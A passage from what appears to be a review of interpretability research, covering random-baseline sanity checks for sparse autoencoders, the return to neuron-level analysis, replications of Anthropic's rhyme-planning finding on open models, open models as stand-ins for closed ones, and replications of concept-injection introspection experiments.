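The study doesn't show how common such failures are, because Ronge and colleagues present their cases as examples rather than a representative sample. They argue that even a few easily found failures are a concern if people want to use SAEs for safety. That argument is sound for a safety device, which has to work every time. A researcher who uses SAEs to generate hypotheses can tolerate some bad labels, as long as someone tests each feature before relying on it.

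### Random dictionaries with good scores

Individual examples can't show whether SAEs generally find something real, so researchers use summary scores. Other teams asked what those scores would be if there were little or nothing to find, much as neuroscientists once scanned a dead salmon to check whether their methods would report brain activity.

Thomas Heap and colleagues, in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025), trained SAEs on transformers with random weights and found features that seemed about as interpretable as those from trained networks. A random network still carries information about which tokens it received, so an SAE can find a feature for a common word or for a string such as "coff". The feature reflects a real pattern in the text, but a good interpretability score doesn't show that the network learned that pattern.

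Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised parts of the SAE instead of the model. They began with artificial data whose correct features they knew. They created 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and generated each data point by adding up about 20 of them. They then trained four types of SAE with the right dictionary size and sparsity.

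When every feature was equally common, three of the four SAE types explained about 67% of the variation in the data but found almost none of the true features (one found 3 out of 3,200). The fourth, TopK, found 99.9%, so the task was solvable. TopK keeps a fixed number of the strongest features for each input and sets the rest to zero. In a more realistic version, where some features were much more common than others, all four types explained 71% of the variation, but TopK found 43% of the features and the others only 7–9%, nearly all of them common ones. A good reconstruction therefore doesn't show that an SAE has found the right features.

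Nobody knows the right features for real language models, so Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with three restricted versions. In the first, the decoder vectors stayed at their random starting values throughout training, and in the second, the encoder vectors did. In the third, the decoder vectors could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to their starting values.

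They used four standard measures:

- **Reconstruction** is the share of the variation in the model's activations that the SAE explains.
- **Interpretability** is the accuracy of a language model that reads a feature's description and predicts which passages will activate the feature.
- **Probing** tests whether a single feature can identify a concept, such as positive reviews. Guessing gives 0.50.
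- **Editing** tests whether swapping feature values can change one fact and leave others alone. For example, the model should place Paris in Japan but still say that Parisians speak French.

In layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, one common type of SAE had these scores:

| Version of the SAE | Reconstruction | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Decoder kept near its random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
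| Decoder frozen | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder frozen | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The version with a decoder near its random start scored 0.88 on interpretability, compared with 0.90 for the fully trained SAE. Korznikov and colleagues overstate their results when they conclude that their baselines "match" trained SAEs. Their headline comparison uses the best baseline for each measure, and no single baseline comes close on all of them. When they repeated the training with three random seeds in several models and layers, trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of reconstruction, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing.

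The best baseline is also less random than it seems. A vector of length 1 that has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its starting value can contain a learned component of length 0.6, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of a random start falling this close to any given meaningful direction is below 10⁻³¹⁵. The decoder vectors therefore can't line up closely with such directions, but the learned component could still be useful. A stricter limit of 0.95 reduces the maximum learned component to about 0.31. Reconstruction then fell to 0.69 and probing to 0.64, while editing was still 0.68.

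The interpretability score has a more specific weakness as a test of this baseline, because it depends on when a feature is active, which the encoder determines, and the encoder was still trained. With the encoder frozen, which is a much harder test, only about 30% of the features scored above 0.7. The fully trained SAE averaged 0.90, so the score did distinguish learned features from random ones in the case where the difference should have been easiest to detect.

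The probing result raises more doubt about SAEs. With a completely frozen decoder, a single feature could still identify a concept with 69% accuracy, compared with 72% after full training. In a dictionary of 73,728 features, some feature will probably correlate with almost any concept by chance, so finding one good feature for a concept is weak evidence that the SAE has isolated it.

Korznikov and colleagues describe their work as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs rather than a judgment on SAEs themselves, and their results support that reading. A score of 0.90 means little without a random baseline's score to compare it with. A small team could run this check, since each SAE took about 12 hours on one A100 card, and a trained SAE and its three baselines would therefore take about two days. Korznikov and colleagues did not test transcoders, the type of dictionary that Jacopin used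 in his rhyme experiments.

### Choosing features by their effects

SAEs had also done worse than even simple baselines on *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark for steering. In response, Dana Arad, Aaron Mueller and Yonatan Belinkov argued in *SAEs Are Good for Steering – If You Select the Right Features* (2025) that researchers had been choosing features in the wrong way.

Researchers usually choose which SAE features to steer with by looking at the texts that activate each feature, or at a label based on those texts. Arad and colleagues distinguish features that mainly reflect what the model has just read from features that have an understandable effect on what it writes next. Few features scored well on both properties. When they discarded the features with little effect on the output, steering worked two to three times better, and SAEs became competitive with methods that need labelled examples.

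Anthropic's own results support the same conclusion. According to Ronge and colleagues, Templeton's team found that the effect of removing a feature was much less closely related to the feature's activation than to an estimate of the feature's influence on the output. More recently, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) reported that a feature's connections to later parts of the model predict whether the feature will steer behaviour.

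This is a good answer to the claim that SAEs can't steer. The pigeon feature, for example, may have only detected birds in the input, in which case nobody should have expected it to produce pigeons in the output. Ronge and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from the opposite direction, recommending that researchers pay less attention to what activates a feature and more to what the feature does. However, accepting this answer means giving up part of the original claim. If a readable label is little guide to a feature's effect, researchers have to test interpretation and control separately.

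The challenge from random baselines remains even with better selection, because a partly random dictionary with tens of thousands of features may also contain some that steer well, and the same selection method might find them. Running that method on the frozen SAEs would show how much of the improvement comes from the learned dictionary and how much from having many candidates.

### A second look at neurons

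All this work was based on the assumption that individual neurons respond to too many unrelated things to be studied directly. Researchers at Goodfire and Anthropic challenged that assumption in late 2026. Both companies are well funded, so their work isn't low-compute replication. But if they are right, small teams would benefit, because they could study the neurons in any open model without training a dictionary.

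Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a model's computation can be described as sparsely with MLP neurons as with SAE features. They used the neurons to trace circuits.

*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay by Nick Cammarata that Goodfire published in October 2026, is the broadest challenge to the old view. Cammarata had helped produce some of the original evidence for that view. In 2019, he and Chris Olah found a circuit in an image-recognition network in which a car detector seemed to spread its information across several unrelated dog neurons, and it became a standard example of superposition. Cammarata now argues that they misread the circuit, because no later part of the network combines those dog neurons to recover the car. He also retrained the network with a more modern architecture and found that 99–100% of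 the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret, where he had earlier found almost none.

Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of "neuron poles" in the language model Qwen3 32B have one main job, and about 7% more have two related jobs. A pole is the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation, so a neuron that activates positively for one thing and negatively for another counts as two clean poles. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues reported that the median neuron in their small model scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability. Cammarata attributes the difference to better tools and more modern models. He also thinks many apparently unrelated responses have a common origin. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then learned to detect "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain the sequence "iy".

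The 90% figure comes from a preliminary audit, and Cammarata says it depends on how one distinguishes one job from two and how many weak activations one counts. He calls the essay a working hypothesis. Critics of SAE labels could object here too that a person who expects to find a single theme can often find one.

A companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), examined Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that sends each token through only some of its MLPs, called experts. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations in the chosen experts raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. Most neurons had one role, or one role that mattered far more than the rest, though Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons do have unrelated roles. AI agents wrote descriptions of the neurons, and another model used these to tell passages that activated a neuron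 from random text with 95% accuracy, though random text is an easy comparison. In a harder test, the descriptions were used to simulate a neuron's strong activations token by token, which undid 73% of the recoverable damage from removing the neuron.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) of Anthropic looked at what each neuron adds to the residual stream instead of what activates it. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active on text about two seemingly unrelated subjects, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and John the Evangelist, the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it adds the token "John". The neuron's automatic label, which is based on its activations, doesn't mention John. Neurons added two unrelated concepts at the same time in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

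That result is narrower than Cammarata's. A neuron that added one concept in one text and an unrelated concept in another, but never both at once, would pass Anthropic's test despite having two functions.

Shone and Dunlap (2026) tried neurons on practical tasks in a second article, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. Neurons steered open models about as well as trained methods did, so they already compete with trained dictionaries for one of the uses that made SAEs attractive. They were better than keyword search at detecting harmful text, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

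Support for SAEs at Anthropic has also weakened for other reasons. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team has moved away from its long-term aim of breaking models down into interpretable components and now concentrates on work that can help with safety within about 18 months. Lindsey's reasons include growing concern that models do more of their reasoning without writing it down.

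An outside group writing as inneratom-ai (2026) checked the neuron claims within weeks. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, published in November 2026, repeated Goodfire's sparsity measurement on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. The group measured how many neurons a model must keep on each token to limit the rise in its loss to 2.9%. In Gemma 3, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The same pattern appeared in the three other families of conventional models the group tested, although the number rose much less in some.

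Both measurements can be right, because the share of neurons needed for a token can fall while the number needed rises. The share shows that most neurons are dispensable on any one token, but the number is a better guide to how much a researcher would have to read to follow the computation. By that standard, larger models are getting harder to understand.

inneratom-ai also found that Goodfire's figure depends on what one includes. Goodfire had left one MLP, which processes every token, untouched. Counting its neurons raises the share that the model keeps from 7.8% to about 18%, or to 12% if one ranks all the neurons together and keeps only as many as the loss limit requires. In two other models built from experts, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the way the model sorts tokens between experts. Grouping the same tokens with a standard clustering method made the neurons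 look almost as selective. inneratom-ai had not yet run that check on Goodfire's model, or tested the claim that 90% of neuron poles have one main job.

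## Rhyme planning: testing a closed-model result on small open models

Outsiders could check Goodfire's neuron claims directly, but not Anthropic's 2025 finding that Claude 3.5 Haiku chooses a rhyme before it writes the line, because that model is closed. Researchers have instead looked for the same mechanism in open models. Most found that they could change the rhyme by intervening at the end of the previous line, but few found the mechanism at the exact place Anthropic had named.

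### The original experiment

Anthropic's team asked Claude to complete a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Claude wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". A model could improvise this line, choosing a rhyme only when it reaches the last word, or plan it by choosing "rabbit" first and writing towards it.

To find out which, the team traced the causes of "rabbit" with a CLT. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active on the line break, before Claude had written any of the second line. The team then suppressed both features and added a "green" feature from another poem, trying this at one token at a time. The ending changed only when they did this at the line break. Suppressing "rabbit" changed the middle of the line as well as its ending, producing "His hunger was a powerful habit". In a random sample of 25 poems, adding a planned word at the line break made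 Claude end its line with that word 70% of the time.

*What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) points out that much of this evidence consists of a few persuasive examples. The test of different positions used one poem. Anthropic also found features for planned words in only about half of the poems it examined, either because the dictionary missed them or because Claude doesn't always plan.

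### Three claims, seven combinations

The three claims that Jacopin tested are:

- The intervention works at one position and has no effect elsewhere.
- That position is the line break, several words before the rhyme.
- Features for the planned word are active there before the model writes the line.

The first claim could be true of a model that improvises, because pushing a model towards a word should work best just before it chooses that word. Evidence of planning therefore has to come from the other two claims.

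Jacopin used four base models, which are not trained to follow instructions: Qwen3 0.6B and 1.7B, Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 2 2B. With open CLTs for each, he tested seven combinations of model, transcoder and rhyme on one consumer graphics card. Anthropic had found its features by tracing back from a finished rhyme. Jacopin instead compared every feature's decoder vector with the model's vocabulary, kept the features that pointed to English words, and grouped those words by sound. This method finds features that push a word into the output, but it could miss features that represent a planned word less directly.

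One of Jacopin's poems ends "She wandered in the dark about, / And found a hidden passage", with the last word missing. He suppressed features for words that rhyme with "about", added one for "around", and measured the probability that "around" would come next. He did this at every token of the poem and at eight strengths.

| Model | Features in the transcoder | Probability of the added word, no steering | Highest probability with steering |
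|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 426,000 | 5 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.48 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 524,000 | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.85 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 16,000 per layer | 3 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.009 |
| Qwen3 0.6B and 1.7B (four combinations) | 20,000 per layer | 3 × 10⁻⁸ to 3 × 10⁻⁷ | 5 × 10⁻⁶ or less |

In all seven combinations, steering worked at a single position. In six, this was the last token of the prompt, and in the seventh it was the token before that. The position was never a line break. The effect was large enough to change what the model would write only in Gemma and Llama. Jacopin also re-analysed earlier runs with 444 pairings of a poem and an alternative rhyme. Steering had a clear effect in 247 of them, and in all 247 it was strongest at the last token.

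A reviewer objected that this might not show when the model commits to a rhyme, because the added features push words into the output and so would work best next to the output in any case. Jacopin tested the objection on three combinations by swapping the added feature for ten random features and then for ten random directions. The reviewer was largely right about position. Random features promoted their own top words most strongly at the last token in all ten cases on Gemma, nine on Llama and six on Qwen.

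The rhyme features did, however, have much larger effects than random features on Gemma and Llama. They raised their own words to probabilities of 0.48 on Gemma and 0.85 on Llama, while no random feature raised its own word above 0.000004 on Gemma or 0.003 on Llama. On Qwen, the rhyme feature was only about four times as strong as the best random one, so Jacopin doesn't count that result as specific to the feature. The effect also disappeared when he ran the procedure on a copy of Gemma with random weights.

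The informative finding is therefore that the line break had no effect. Jacopin also looked for a plan there directly, by checking whether each active feature in one poem per combination pointed to the coming rhyme. Such features were about as common mid-line as at line breaks, or more common. In Llama, for example, they made up 2.1% of active features mid-line and 1.0% at line breaks.

### Giving the model a line to plan

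The prompts in the main experiment stopped just before the rhyme, so the model had nothing left to plan. Jacopin therefore cut the poems at the line break before the last line, steered there, and let the models write the whole line. He collected 8,640 lines from four combinations, one of which used a larger Gemma transcoder with 2.5 million features.

Steering at the line break strongly affected the next word but barely affected the rhyme. With the smaller Gemma transcoder, "around" was the first word in 703 of 720 steered lines and in none of the 720 unsteered lines. A typical result was "Around the beach he soon found out", which still rhymes with "about".

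The number of these lines that ended with the sound of "around" rose from 21 to 38, which fell short of the criterion Jacopin had set in advance. The rise is also misleading, because a line that opens with "around" may repeat it at the end. When he counted only the lines with that ending that did not contain the word itself, he found 17 without steering and none with it. He chose this stricter count after seeing the data, but an effect as large as Anthropic's 70% would have been obvious under either count.

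Unlike all these tests, activation patching does not depend on having found the right features, because it copies a state that the model itself produced. Jacopin wrote pairs of poems that were identical up to the last word of the third line, which set up a different rhyme in each poem. He copied the residual stream at every layer from the following line break in one poem to the same position in the other, then had Gemma 2 2B generate the fourth line.

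With patching, 11 of 1,260 lines had the other poem's rhyme, compared with 4 of 1,260 without it, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.12). Gemma produced the expected rhyme in only 357 of the unpatched lines, but if the line break had carried the rhyme, patching should still have switched hundreds of lines. The copied states differed slightly between the two poems, so the line break held some information about the word before it, but that information had little or no effect on the rhyme. Jacopin could not repeat the test on Llama, which rhymed in at most 8% of lines on poems of this kind.

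Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, had already tried the carrot couplet on the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 2B, which wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". They counted a feature as planning if it corresponded to a later word and suppressing it early both changed the words in between and removed the later word. No feature for "habit" met these criteria. The features for "habit" affected the output only when the model was due to write that word.

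The team tested only one couplet, but they did find planning when the same model wrote code. In one task, a feature for "sort" was active before the model wrote the first word of its program. When they suppressed the feature, the model started a different program, which failed its tests. The method can therefore detect planning in this model, which makes the couplet result more convincing.

### A boundary condition

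Jacopin says his experiments did not reproduce the line-break claims, but he does not claim to have refuted them. He estimates that Claude 3.5 Haiku is 100 to 1,000 times larger than his models. His dictionaries were also narrower, he found his features by a different method, and he had no published steering strength to follow. The features he tried to suppress were inactive at the position where steering worked, so he was adding a negative push there, whereas Anthropic had switched off an active plan.

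Patching needs no dictionary, chosen feature or steering strength, so the patching result rules out several of these explanations for Gemma 2 2B. It can't rule out that planning at the line break appears only in larger models. Jacopin concluded in an earlier version of his paper that the small models improvise. He now treats this as the simplest explanation rather than a finding, after reviewers argued that failing to find a plan doesn't show that none exists.

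### Larger open models

The obvious next step is to test bigger models. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* covers five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. It defines planning as having an internal representation of a later word that both causes the model to write that word (forward planning) and shapes the words leading up to it (backward planning).

The clearest results come from a simpler task than poetry, choosing between "a" and "an". After "Someone who handles financial records is", the model should write "an" only because "accountant" comes next. The two smallest models always chose "a", while the 14-billion-parameter model got more than 80% of the "an" cases right. Features for "accountant" were active before the model wrote the article. Removing features like these made "an" less likely, and strengthening them made it more likely, even in the middle-sized models that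 often got the article wrong.

Planning was much weaker in couplets. Hanna and Ameisen suppressed the features for the first line's rhyme and added those for another rhyme. The two largest models then switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, while the largest normally rhymes around 60% of the time. However, the words before the rhyme did not adapt much. With steering still on, the model was just as likely to reach the new rhyme from the original line as from the one it had written under steering. Their circuits suggest that planning is weak because, near the end of the second line, the model detects that a rhyme is due and retrieves the sound from the first line.

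This work used single-layer transcoders, although Jacopin cites it as having reproduced rhyme planning with CLTs. Its title describes the article task better than the couplets.

Maar and colleagues used activation steering instead of transcoders. For each of 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, they averaged the activations at the end of lines with one rhyme, subtracted the average for another rhyme, and added the difference to the activations at a single token. They used ten rhyme sounds with 85 training lines for each, and the project's page on the funding site Manifund gives the computing cost as $600 to $800. Steering on the last word of the first line changed the rhyme in every model, but steering on the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B.

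*Where's the Plan?* found a similar result by patching 14 models. Copying the state at the line break from a poem with a different rhyme switched the rhyme in 67% of lines in Gemma 3 27B, but in 7% or fewer in every other model, including Llama 3.1 70B. Copying the state at the last word switched the rhyme in most of them. The signal that the study's probes found in the largest Qwen3 and Llama models is therefore another case of information that is present in a model but has little effect on its output.

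In Gemma 3 27B, the rhyme information moves from the last word to the line break partway through the network. Patching the last word changes the rhyme up to about layer 30 of 62, after which patching the line break does. Five attention heads that attend from the line break to the last word account for about 90% of the effect. These estimates are rough because they come from five pairs of poems with 20 lines each.

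| Study | Open models | Effect of intervening at the end of the first line | Connection to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nainani and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B | No planning features found in one couplet | No authors from Anthropic |
| Jacopin | Four, 0.6B to 2.6B | None on the rhyme at the line break | None |
| *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* | Five, 0.6B to 14B | New rhyme about 40% of the time in the two largest | One author works there; the other did the work in its Fellows programme |
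| Maar and colleagues | 23, 1B to 32B | Last word: all models. Line break: clearly in two Gemma models | One of the four also co-wrote the original study |
| *Where's the Plan?* | 14, 0.6B to 70B | Last word: most models. Line break: one Gemma model | None; both authors are at Stanford |

Size alone can't explain this pattern, because Gemma 2 9B uses the line break while a Llama model almost eight times as large doesn't. Jacopin suggests looking for the smallest model that reproduces Anthropic's whole result, but there may be no general size threshold. Something in the design or training of certain Gemma models seems to matter, but nobody has worked out what it is.

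The studies also disagree about what counts as planning. Maar and colleagues call implicit planning "universal", largely because steering on the last word works everywhere. That result alone is weak evidence of planning. A model that improvises its rhyme still has to use the last word's representation, so changing that representation would change the rhyme too.

Their better evidence comes from the words leading up to the rhyme. They took second lines the models had written, removed the final word and the whole first line, and asked the model to complete the rest. It chose a word with the original rhyme more often than chance, so the remaining words had been leading towards that sound. Meaning could account for some of this, since a line that follows "night" may stay on the subject of darkness and end naturally in "light". Steering towards a new rhyme had a similar effect on the unfinished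 lines, but the steering vectors could also carry some of the meaning of the words used to make them.

Jacopin reran the method on three of the 23 models. Steering cut the rhyming rate of Llama 3.2 3B from 60% to 30% but raised that of Gemma 2 2B by 20 percentage points. He points out that the vectors' lengths differ tenfold between models, so multiplying them all by 1.5 steers the models by very different amounts. But he always steered about 80% of the way through the network, whereas Maar and colleagues searched for the best layer in each model and found that last-word steering usually works in early layers. This makes his results a poor test of the main finding, though they are still a good reason to be careful when comparing models.

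### When an open model can stand in for a closed one

Some of Anthropic's other findings on Claude 3.5 Haiku did carry over to small models. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues report, in a joint post from five organisations including Anthropic, that Gemma 2 2B completes "The state containing Dallas has its capital in" partly by activating features for Texas and then features for Austin, much as Haiku does. They add that behaviours found in small models are often less "exciting" than Haiku's. A researcher who can study only an open model needs a way to tell in advance which findings will transfer.

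Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, tried to measure this. The team, from Meta, compared eleven models, some of them closed, on questions with a fixed set of answers. Many closed models reveal the probabilities of their likeliest next tokens, and for a yes-no question these give

ℓ = log P(yes) − log P(no)

If the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.8 and "no" 0.2, ℓ is log 4, or about 1.4. The team then deleted one sentence from the prompt and measured how far ℓ fell. If the deletion makes the two answers equally likely, ℓ drops to 0, so the sentence contributed 1.4. Two models agree in their predictions if their values of ℓ rise and fall together across questions. They agree in their reasons, at least in this limited sense, if the same sentences contribute to ℓ in both.

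On a set of yes-no reading questions, one model's predictions typically accounted for 72% of the variation in another's, but the effects of deleting sentences in one model accounted for 45% of the variation in those effects in another. When the team deleted single words instead, the figure was 17%. Open models matched closed ones about as well as they matched each other.

The gap between agreement on predictions and agreement on reasons is partly an artefact, because two models that both answer correctly will agree on which questions deserve a "yes" even if their confidence varies in unrelated ways. Among questions with the same correct answer, agreement on predictions fell to between 41% and 50% while agreement on reasons stayed at about 43%, so most of the gap disappeared. Similar answers were therefore poor evidence that two models are similar in other respects.

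Similarities inside the models were also a poor guide to which sentences affected their answers. The open models attended to nearly the same parts of the text, with one model's attention accounting for about 90% of the variation in another's, but one model's attention barely predicted which sentences affected another model's answer. Deleting a sentence also changed the final activations of different models by similar amounts, but how far the change pushed one model towards "yes" or "no" was only weakly related to how far it pushed another.

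An open model can still help predict a closed model's behavior on some prompts. Chlenski and colleagues used Qwen 2.5 14B to guess which sentence mattered most to GPT-4o's answer. On the third of prompts where a single sentence most strongly supported Qwen's answer, the guess was right 82% of the time, compared with 63% for picking the sentence by word overlap. On the remaining prompts it was right 47% of the time. A researcher can sort prompts this way using the open model alone. Sorting them by Qwen's confidence in its answer did not help.

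The study could not include Claude because Anthropic doesn't give users these probabilities. It also tested only which parts of a text influence an answer. Chlenski and colleagues warn that deleting text may be the wrong test for claims about circuits, and they recommend checking a stand-in at the same level as the claim.

For rhyme planning, that means intervening inside both models. Gemma 3 27B looks like the best open substitute for Haiku because it also uses the line break. Patching Gemma there changed the rhyme sound, but this doesn't show that Gemma had already chosen a particular word, as Anthropic says Haiku does. Anthropic could run Jacopin's patching test on Haiku, which needs no transcoder, and publish the share of lines that switch. The result would be directly comparable with those from open models.

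## Introspection: one experiment repeated by many teams

Anthropic has also tested whether Claude can report on its own activations. A researcher adds a concept to the residual stream and asks the model whether it notices anything. At least seven teams have repeated this experiment on open models. Their results often seem to contradict each other, and two teams reached opposite conclusions about the same model. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in when the teams added the concept, which layers they tried and what they counted as a success.

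### How to inject a concept

Language models learn to talk about thoughts and feelings from human writing, so a model can describe its inner state without the description depending on its activations. To get round this problem, Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, put a known concept into the model and checked whether its answers changed to match. The procedure has five steps:

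1. **Make a vector.** The researcher asks the model to talk about a word, such as "bread", and records the residual stream at one layer just before the answer. Subtracting the average recording for many other words leaves a vector for "bread".
2. **Explain the experiment.** An opening message informs the model that the researcher is able to plant "thoughts" in its mind and will do this on half of the trials.
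3. **Ask.** The researcher asks whether the model detects an injected thought and, if so, what it is about.
4. **Inject.** From the line break before the question until the end of the answer, the researcher replaces the residual stream h at the chosen layer with h + αv, where v is the vector and α is the strength.
5. **Score.** Another language model grades the answer. To count as a success, the answer must be coherent, claim a detection, do so before mentioning the concept, and name the right concept.

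The order matters because steering makes a model write about the concept anyway. A model that had already written a sentence about bread could work out from its own words that something was wrong.

Lindsey's definition of introspective awareness also has four parts. The model's description of its state must be accurate, it must depend on that state, and that dependence must not run through the model's written output. The model must also represent the state as its own, not just turn an impulse to say "bread" into the word "bread". Lindsey accepts that the experiment offers only indirect evidence for this last part. The reasoning is that an impulse to say "bread" would not by itself produce a "yes", so the model must first have registered that something was unusual.

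Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best setting, an injection strength of 2 at a layer roughly two-thirds of the way through the model. In 100 trials without an injection, the production models never claimed to detect one. The vectors also didn't make Opus 4.1 answer "yes" to unrelated questions whose correct answer was "no". In another version of the prompt, the model could talk about any concept after answering "no". The detection rate was still 18%, so the model probably wasn't answering "yes" just to mention the injected concept.

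Lindsey also tried vectors with no known meaning. Random vectors had to be about four times as large to have any effect, and even then worked in only 9 of 100 trials. Reversed concept vectors worked about as well as the originals at a strength of 4. In both cases, the concepts Opus named, such as "mirror" and "Pennsylvania", followed no obvious pattern. This was an early hint that a model might detect an injection without being able to identify its content.

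### Seven replications

Several teams stayed close to the original experiment and scored written answers. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) used two of the largest open models. The independent researcher who rented an eight-GPU server tested one of the two, Llama 3.1 405B. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) mainly used Gemma 3 27B. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) added a new kind of trial.

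Other teams measured how strongly the model favoured "yes" over "no", which can reveal changes too small to alter the answer. *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) used a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters. *Detecting the Disturbance* (Hahami, Sinha and colleagues, 2026), originally titled *Feeling the Strength but Not the Source*, used Llama 3.1 8B. *Introspection or entropy?*, an online write-up by a single author, covers 14 models.

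| Study | Model | Strength (α) | When steering is on | Scoring | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey | Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | 2 | Question and answer | Claims detection, then names the concept | About 20%; no false alarms in 100 trials |
| Lederman and Mahowald | Qwen3 235B and Llama 3.1 405B | 3.5–6 (Qwen), 7–10 (Llama) | Question and answer | Detection and naming separately | Detection up to 54% and 32%; naming up to 14% and 13%; no false alarms |
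| Independent researcher | Llama 3.1 405B | 5–18 | Modelled on Lindsey | Same as Lindsey | 0 of 400; no false alarms in 80 trials |
| Macar and colleagues | Gemma 3 27B | Mostly 2 or 4 | Modelled on Lindsey | Detection and naming separately | Detection 11% at strength 2 and 39% at strength 4; no false alarms |
| Singh and colleagues | Mainly four models, 27B to 72B | Best of several | Question only, except in Gemma | Choice of two or three explanations | Two clear successes with two options; none with three |
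| Pearson-Vogel and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 20, across 22 layers | Earlier messages only | Probability of "yes" | 0.3%, or 39.9% with an informative prompt; false alarms 0.2% and 0.8% |
| Hahami and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | 1–5 | One sentence of the prompt | Shift towards "yes", compared with factual questions | No difference from factual questions |
| *Introspection or entropy?* | 14 models from five families | 3.5–6 | Question and answer | Shift towards "yes", compared with factual questions | No difference on average |

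The strengths are not comparable between studies because the teams scaled their vectors differently.

### Detecting an injection without naming it

Lederman and Mahowald injected 821 concepts at many layers and strengths, in nearly 88,000 trials. Both models output claims of detection at every layer tested, but none in the 80 trials without an injection. At the best layer, 53.9% of Qwen's coherent answers and 31.7% of Llama's included such a claim. At most 13.9% of Qwen's coherent answers and 12.9% of Llama's named the injected concept correctly. These percentages exclude incoherent answers, which were common at high strengths, so they can't be compared directly with Lindsey's 20%.

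When Qwen named the wrong concept, it named "apple" 74.8% of the time. "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21.3%. Lederman and Mahowald argue that a model with some access to the injected concept would make wrong guesses related to it. Their grading method weakens this argument. They instructed the grader to accept any guess in the same area of meaning, such as "weather" for "lightning", so only unrelated guesses were counted as wrong.

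Their other experiments give better evidence that detection and naming are separate:

- **A hint.** They put the injected word into the model's earlier reply, in place of "Ok". This raised Qwen's naming rate by up to 17.7 percentage points but its detection rate by at most 11.4.
- **Steering that stops before the answer.** Qwen's detection rate hardly changed, but it mentioned the right concept much less often when the injection was in the middle or later layers.
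- **Timing.** Qwen's wrong guesses came about 12 words into the answer. Correct ones came later, after about 15 words when the injection was at layer 20 and 43 words when it was at layer 35.

The second and third results suggest that the model often names the right concept because continued steering eventually pushes that word into the answer.

Macar and colleagues found a similar separation inside Gemma. They used transcoders to identify "gate" features, which favour the answer "no" when nothing unusual has happened. An injection activates very many other features, each of which weakly suppresses the gates. When the team cancelled the injection's effect on the most important gates, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. When Gemma's answer already began by claiming a detection, the rate at which it named the right concept fell only from 57.7% to 46.2%. The model therefore still had information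 about the concept when it no longer reported an injection.

### A general push towards "yes"

Detection rates are only meaningful if the injection doesn't make the model more likely to agree with claims in general. Lederman and Mahowald found little sign of this with ordinary factual questions, but more with questions that closely resembled the original prompt. At one setting, steering led Qwen to claim in 29% of answers that it could feel hands. At the same setting, it agreed in 16.3% of answers that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Qwen claimed to detect real injections more often than it agreed with either of these claims, so a bias toward agreement doesn't explain the whole effect.

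At many layers, however, injecting the model also made it say that a different, fictional model had received an injection. It had no evidence about the other model, so at those layers its claims about itself are poor evidence of introspection. In an earlier version of their paper, Lederman and Mahowald focused on the layers where the model reported its own injections much more often than injections into the other model, and took the gap as a sign of direct access to its internal states. They later noticed that the prompt about the other model was longer. When they used an equally long prompt to ask about the model itself, its detection rate fell too. A short prompt about another model restored part of the gap, but they are now less confident in their original interpretation.

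Counting "yes" answers can also hide a push towards "yes". Let L be log P(yes) − log P(no), the measure that Chlenski's team used to compare models. If the model can only answer "yes" or "no", the probability of "yes" is

P(yes) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᴸ)

Suppose an injection raises L by 5. If L starts at −2, P(yes) goes from 12% to 95%. If L starts at −10, as it might for "Is the Earth flat?", P(yes) goes from 0.005% to 0.7%, and the model will still almost always answer no. Lindsey counted answers in the control, so it could have missed a large shift in L.

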